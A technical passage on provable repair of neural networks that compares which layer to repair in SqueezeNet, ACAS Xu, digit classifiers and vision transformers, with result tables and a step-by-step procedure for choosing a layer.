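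The study by You and colleagues included REASSURE and the multi-layer tool by Refaeli and Katz. REASSURE needs at least three fully connected layers in a row, which ruled out several of the networks. Refaeli and Katz's tool ran out of memory on an ImageNet classifier with 249 layers. The study used separate images for repair, selection and final testing, which avoids the overlap in Fu and Li's MNIST test. On average, methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole model raised accuracy by 0.17%, while REASSURE and the multi-layer tool lowered it by 0.50%. The study did not count a proof as a benefit, so it mainly shows that whole-model training was the better choice for a user who only wants higher average accuracy.

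## Which layer should be repaired?

Users of single-layer methods must choose which layer to repair, and Sotoudeh and Thakur leave rules for choosing it to future work. But the algebra of a decoupled network shows when repairing a given layer cannot work, and the published tests give some idea of how the other layers compare.

### What one layer can change at one input

Fix an input x, and let v be the list of values that enter layer i, with a 1 at the end to supply the biases. If a repair adds a matrix Δ to the value weights of layer i, the sums into that layer change by Δv. The layer's mask then sets the entries for its off units to zero, and each later layer multiplies the result by its own weights and applies its own mask. None of these matrices depends on Δ, so we can multiply them into a single matrix D:

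N(x; Δ) = N(x) + DΔv.

D has one row per output and one column per unit in layer i. For a smooth activation function, the masks hold slopes instead of zeros and ones.

In the running example at x = 1.5, v is (1.5, 1). Since h₁ is off, D is (0, −1, 1). The sum into h₂ changes by 1.5Δ₂ and the sum into h₃ changes by 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄, so the output changes by −1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄, the same expression as before.

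Because v always contains a 1, some Δ can turn Δv into any vector u we like. For a single input, layer i therefore has a repair exactly when some u satisfies

A(N(x) + Du) ≤ b.

This is a small linear program with one variable per unit in the layer, instead of one per weight.

If every unit in some hidden layer from i onward is off, D is zero and changing layer i has no effect on the output. If only a few are on, D has low rank, because its rank can't exceed the number of units on in any of those layers. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 3, 1 and 2, and only one unit in its last hidden layer is on, with weights 2, 1 and −1 to the three outputs. Changing a hidden layer can affect the scores only through that unit. If the unit's value changes by t, the scores become 3 + 2t, 1 + t and 2 − t. Class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 only if t ≤ −2, and at least as high as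 class 3 only if t ≥ 0.5, so no change to a hidden layer can give class 2 the highest score. Raising class 2's output bias by more than 2 does.

If a single input can be repaired at one layer, it can also be repaired at any later layer. The D of layer i is the D of layer i + 1 multiplied by two more matrices, so layer i + 1 can produce every output change that layer i can. At an output layer without an activation function, D is the identity matrix, and the layer can produce any output. This argument requires that the repair can change the later layer's biases, or that at least one value entering that layer is nonzero.

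### Several inputs share one change

Each input has its own D and v, but all inputs share Δ. In the output layer, D is the same for every input, so only v differs. If one input's v is the average of the vectors v of two others, its scores change by the average of their changes. In an output layer that receives 100 values, v has 101 entries, so at most 101 inputs can have linearly independent vectors v.

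In a hidden layer, two inputs with similar v may have different D, which provides another way to repair them differently. A later layer can therefore fail on a list of inputs even though it could repair each of them alone. Inputs in the same linear region share every D, and their vectors v depend affinely on x, which causes the three-point conflict that no layer can fix.

A repair is guaranteed to exist if the stacked parameter Jacobians of all the inputs form a matrix with linearly independent rows (full row rank). This matrix has one row per output per input. When its rows are independent, we can find a Δ for any combination of output changes, so we can pick a permitted output for each input and solve for a Δ that reaches them all. This works for every point specification that permits at least one output at each input. For a classifier, only score differences matter, so it is enough for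 the rows of AJ to be independent. With 752 photographs and nine classes, AJ has 6,016 rows, so a layer with fewer than 6,016 weights can't meet this condition.

A layer that fails the test may still be repairable, because a specification requires the outputs to satisfy inequalities, not to equal exact values. In the running example, where the output had to stay between −0.8 and −0.4, the Jacobian for the four key points had a rank of only 3, but changing Δ₂ alone was enough to repair the network.

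By linear-programming duality, no repair exists exactly when some non-negative combination of the constraints cancels every weight and leaves a contradiction. In the three-class example, the constraints are t ≤ −2 and −2t ≤ −1, and adding twice the first to the second gives 0 ≤ −5. The nonzero multipliers, here 2 and 1, identify the inputs whose requirements conflict.

### SqueezeNet: most layers work, but some do far more damage

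When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet's ten layers separately, every layer had a repair for up to 400 photographs.

| Photographs | Layers with a repair | Drawdown: best layer | Worst layer | Fastest layer | Time: fastest layer | Slowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 46 s | 3 min 40 s |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 1 min 27 s | 7 min 21 s |
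| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 3 min 3 s | 17 min 56 s |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 6 min 8 s | 58 min 10 s |

With 752 photographs, the solver timed out on one layer. The added photographs may have ruled out the other two layers either because one new photograph could not be corrected from those layers or because the longer list contained a conflict.

Repairing the layer that took the least time always caused a drawdown of more than 30 points, and twice it caused the largest drawdown of any layer. With 400 photographs, drawdown was consistently low for later layers and could be much higher for earlier ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest concentrating on later layers when repairing ImageNet classifiers.

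They don't explain the pattern. Two explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. One is that an early convolutional layer detects simple features that appear in almost every photograph, so changing it affects the network's output on almost every photograph. The other is that the decoupled network keeps its old activation patterns, and an early change passes through more layers whose patterns no longer match their new inputs.

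### The aircraft network: only the last layer works

In the ACAS Xu network, the last of the seven layers could be repaired to meet the constraints at more than 150,000 key points, and the other six provably could not. The number of weights can't be the reason, because the last layer is the smallest. With 50 units in each hidden layer, it has 255 weights and biases, while each layer between two hidden layers has 2,550.

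The single-input condition suggests an explanation that Sotoudeh and Thakur don't give. If few units in the last hidden layer are on at some faulty key point, D may have too low a rank for the sixth layer to correct that point. Every earlier layer then fails there too, so a single key point could rule out all six layers. The proofs apply only to the stricter requirement that each key point get one named advisory.

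In the prosthetic ankle tests of Majd and colleagues, by contrast, two requirements could be satisfied only by repairing a hidden layer. Their last hidden layer has 32 units, so each output has only 33 parameters to satisfy constraints at 150 samples, and the vectors v must be linearly dependent. This may explain why repairing the output layer failed, but their method also lets units in the repaired layer switch on and off, which decoupled repair doesn't.

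### The digit classifier: less damage or more improvement

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired the second and third layers of the three-layer digit classifier on the same sets of lines from clean to foggy digits.

| Lines | Second layer: drawdown | Generalization | Time | Third layer: drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 1 min 55 s | 5.7 | 32.1 | 1.7 s |
| 25 | 1.8 | 35.5 | 2 min 47 s | 5.5 | 38.3 | 3.7 s |
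| 50 | 2.6 | 38.3 | 4 min 29 s | 5.9 | 44.5 | 8.0 s |
| 100 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18.4 s |

Repairing the third layer did more damage here than repairing the earlier one, so the SqueezeNet rule doesn't carry over. But it generalized better every time, by 1.4 to 6.2 points. A user might prefer to repair the third layer if most of their digits are foggy, but not if most are clean.

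The second layer has ten times as many weights, so repairing it may correct the foggy digits with smaller changes to each weight and therefore disturb clean digits less. This is again a guess. The test can't separate the effect of a layer's size from that of its position.

### What the time depends on

In a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 10 outputs, the number of variables depends heavily on the layer.

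| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78,400 | 100 | 78,500 |
| Second | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| Third | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur left out the first layer because of its size. Convolutional layers avoid this problem because their number of weights doesn't depend on the size of the image.

For 100 lines, repairing the second layer took 655.7 seconds, including 623.6 in the solver and 8.0 computing Jacobians. Repairing the third layer took 18.4 seconds, including 12.9 in the solver and 1.0 computing Jacobians. The solver took 48 times as long on the second layer, which has only ten times as many variables.

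Much of the difference probably comes from the number of variables in each constraint. In a third-layer repair, a constraint that compares two classes involves only the weights into those two outputs, at most 202 of the 1,010 variables. In a second-layer repair, the same constraint can involve all 10,100 variables. The constraint matrix can therefore have 50 times as many nonzero entries, although the close match with the factor of 48 may be a coincidence.

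On SqueezeNet, computing the Jacobians took a significant share of the time. PyTorch, the software library the researchers used, had no efficient way to compute them for this network, so their program computed them one at a time. They wrote a faster calculation for the fully connected digit classifier. The aircraft repair took 7.0 seconds in the solver, 1.8 computing the Jacobians, 1.5 listing the regions and 10.9 on other work.

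As a rough rule, computing Jacobians takes most of the time when the network is slow to run and the software computes derivatives row by row. Solving the linear program takes most of the time when the layer has many weights or the specification has many rows. The time to compute Jacobians grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, but the time to solve a linear program can grow much faster than the program's size. Going from 100 to 752 photographs multiplied the repair time for SqueezeNet's fastest layer by 8 and for its slowest by 16.

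Repairs of different layers don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. Sotoudeh and Thakur estimate that repairing all ten layers for 752 photographs would take 1 hour 26 minutes in parallel, compared with more than four hours in sequence.

### The choice when the architecture has to stay the same

Architecture-preserving repair can change the weights of only one layer, k, counting from 0. The choice of k also determines which biases can change. An earlier k frees more biases but requires a sign constraint for every unit in every hidden layer from k onward. For the digit classifier above and 100 images, with each image as its own reference point, the linear programs have the following sizes.

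| k | Weights that may change | Biases that may change | Sign constraints | Class constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78,400 | 210 | 20,000 | 900 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 110 | 10,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 900 |

The sign constraints slow the solver down and also restrict the repair. A unit whose sum is close to zero can move only a little in one direction before it would switch, and choosing an earlier k adds more of these limits to the linear program. The output layer has no such limits, and repairing it this way is the same as a decoupled repair of that layer.

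This probably explains why APRNN took eight times as long as PRDNN when both changed layer 5 of the 9 × 100 network. From there on, the network has three hidden layers of 100 units, which add 30,000 sign constraints to the 900 for the classes.

Tao and colleagues used the following layers in their tests. For polytopes, k is the layer of the final linear program, after earlier programs have flattened the network up to that layer.

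| Test | Network | Output layer | APRNN's k | PRDNN's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 foggy digits | 3 × 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 foggy digits | 9 × 100 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 foggy digits | 9 × 200 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Foggy digits, Hardswish or GELU | 3 × 100 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Rotated 8s, whole polytopes | 9 × 100 | 8 | 8 | 5 (flat regions) |
| Rotated 8s, 500 points | 9 × 100 | 8 | 7 | – |
| Digits with varying pixels | 3 × 100 | 2 | 1 | – |
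| Aircraft rules in 24 boxes | ACAS Xu | 6 | 6 | 6 (sampled points) |
| Aircraft rules everywhere | ACAS Xu | 6 | 6 | – |

In the large ImageNet classifiers, they repaired a convolutional layer in the last block of ResNet152 and a fully connected layer near the end of VGG19. In the final program they never chose layer 0, and for the aircraft rules they always chose the output layer. They report only one k per test for each tool, so we can't tell how much a different k would have changed the outcome. Repairing early layers of the 3 × 100 and 9 × 200 networks may have put PRDNN at a disadvantage, if the SqueezeNet pattern holds there.

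With a polytope specification, repairing a later layer k requires more flattening first. If k is the output layer, the final program has no sign constraints, but the earlier programs have already imposed one for every hidden unit at every vertex.

### Vision transformers: repairing only the last layer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them together. Its encoder layers use attention, which computes from the image how much each patch influences the others. This involves products and exponentials of values that depend on the image, so the encoder isn't piecewise-linear and has no activation pattern to hold fixed. *WARP*, for example, has to use repeated approximations to repair an inner layer of a transformer.

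The last layer, often called the head, usually just multiplies the encoder's output by a matrix and adds biases. If the repair changes only this layer, the encoder's output v is a known vector for each image and D is the identity matrix, so the repair is an ordinary linear program, however complicated the encoder is. Goldberger and colleagues earlier used this property to repair small networks. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PRoViT, a tool based on the same property.

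Their main difficulty was the size of the problem. The smaller of the two standard models they repaired, ViT-B/16, passes 768 values to a head with 1,000 classes, so the head has 769,000 weights and biases. Each image adds 999 constraints. The standard linear program ran out of memory with more than 700 images.

PRoViT changes only the weights of K, the classes that appear in the repair set. For each image, the right class must outscore the other classes in K, whose scores may also change. Its score must also exceed the highest score that the original network gave to any class on that image. Scores outside K stay fixed, so this second constraint replaces hundreds of comparisons.

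That last constraint is stricter than necessary. The original highest score may belong to a class in K, and the linear program could lower that score. If the network already classifies an image correctly, the constraint forces the correct class to score higher than before. Taking the maximum over only the classes outside K would give the same guarantee and permit more repairs.

For 700 images from 14 classes, the reduced program has 10,766 variables and took 261 seconds, while the standard program took 28,115 seconds. The quality was almost the same. Drawdown was 0.024 points with the reduced program and 0.028 with the standard one, and generalization was 11.87 and 12.02, respectively. The advantage shrinks as the number of classes grows. With 2,000 images from 400 classes, repairing the larger ViT-L/32 took 42 hours on a more powerful machine.

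Nawas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the last layer until it classified every image correctly. Checking every answer on a finite list proves that they are all correct, so this method gives the same guarantee whenever it finishes. They compared the two approaches on two vision transformers and two convolutional networks, using rotated photographs with artificial fog, frost, snow or brightness. One set had 2,000 images from 4 classes, and another had 10,000 images from 20 classes.

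| Classifier | Images | Linear program: drawdown | Generalization | Time | Last-layer fine-tuning: drawdown | Generalization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 43.82 | 440 s | 0.22 | 53.40 | 537 s |
| ViT-L/32 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 31.69 | 3,095 s | 3.24 | 36.20 | 3,960 s |
| DeiT | 2,000 | −0.01 | 44.76 | 386 s | 0.28 | 54.33 | 2,282 s |
| DeiT | 10,000 | 0.05 | 31.45 | 2,576 s | 4.33 | 35.75 | 3,050 s |
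| ResNet152 | 2,000 | 11.28 | 52.90 | 1,851 s | 77.92 | 56.58 | 1,323 s |
| ResNet152 | 10,000 | 20.54 | 29.10 | 12,881 s | 77.27 | 23.85 | 6,614 s |
| VGG19 | 2,000 | 1.03 | 50.14 | 621 s | 56.01 | 52.92 | 4,784 s |
| VGG19 | 10,000 | 1.86 | 22.22 | 12,835 s | 38.47 | 21.35 | 2,328 s |

The transformer repairs also show that a repair can succeed when the full-rank test fails by a wide margin. ViT-L/32 passes 1,024 values to its last layer, so at most 1,025 images can have linearly independent vectors v, but the linear program corrected 10,000 images.

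A combined version runs one round of fine-tuning and then the linear program. On ViT-L/32 with 10,000 images, it had a drawdown of 0.74 points and a generalization of 37.76 points, and it generalized better than either approach alone.

Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers and works badly on convolutional networks. The linear-program results in the table support the claim about convolutional networks clearly for ResNet152 but only weakly for VGG19, which lost less than two points. They leave the reason to future work. A transformer's encoder may separate the classes more cleanly, so that small changes in the head are enough, but they did not test this.

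The comparison with fine-tuning every layer provides little evidence about which layer to repair. With 2,000 images, full fine-tuning reduced ViT-L/32's accuracy from 76.97% to 0.17%, close to guessing among 1,000 classes, which suggests poorly chosen training settings. The generalization figures also cover only corrupted images from the repaired classes. If the repair made the network assign foggy images of other classes to those in K, neither that set nor the clean drawdown set would reveal it.

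### A procedure for choosing

There is too little evidence to predict which layer is best to repair, but trying layers systematically takes little enough computation to be practical. The following order puts the fastest checks first.

1. Set aside two groups of labelled inputs that aren't in the specification, one for choosing the layer and one for the final score. Each should contain both ordinary inputs and inputs similar to the faulty ones, including some from classes that the repair doesn't target.
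2. Start with the output layer if it has no activation function. The repaired network is then an ordinary one, and the linear program is usually small. With many classes, change only the weights of the classes in the specification.
3. For each hidden layer, solve the small single-input program for every faulty input. If one has no solution, rule out that layer and all earlier ones for decoupled repair.
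4. Run the full repair on the remaining layers in parallel, starting with the later ones if there isn't enough computing power for all of them. Set a time limit, and record a timeout as unknown.
5. Compare the repaired networks on the first group of inputs, and choose according to how much drawdown the application can bear for the generalization gained. Neither the size of the weight change nor the solving time is a good substitute for this comparison.
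6. If the architecture has to stay the same, move k back from the output layer one layer at a time, because each step adds sign constraints. A failure at one k doesn't rule out an earlier one, and different reference points may also help.
7. If no layer works, use the solver's multipliers to find the conflicting inputs. Check their labels, and check whether the specification demands one answer where several would be acceptable.
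8. Measure the chosen network once on the second group, and report that figure.
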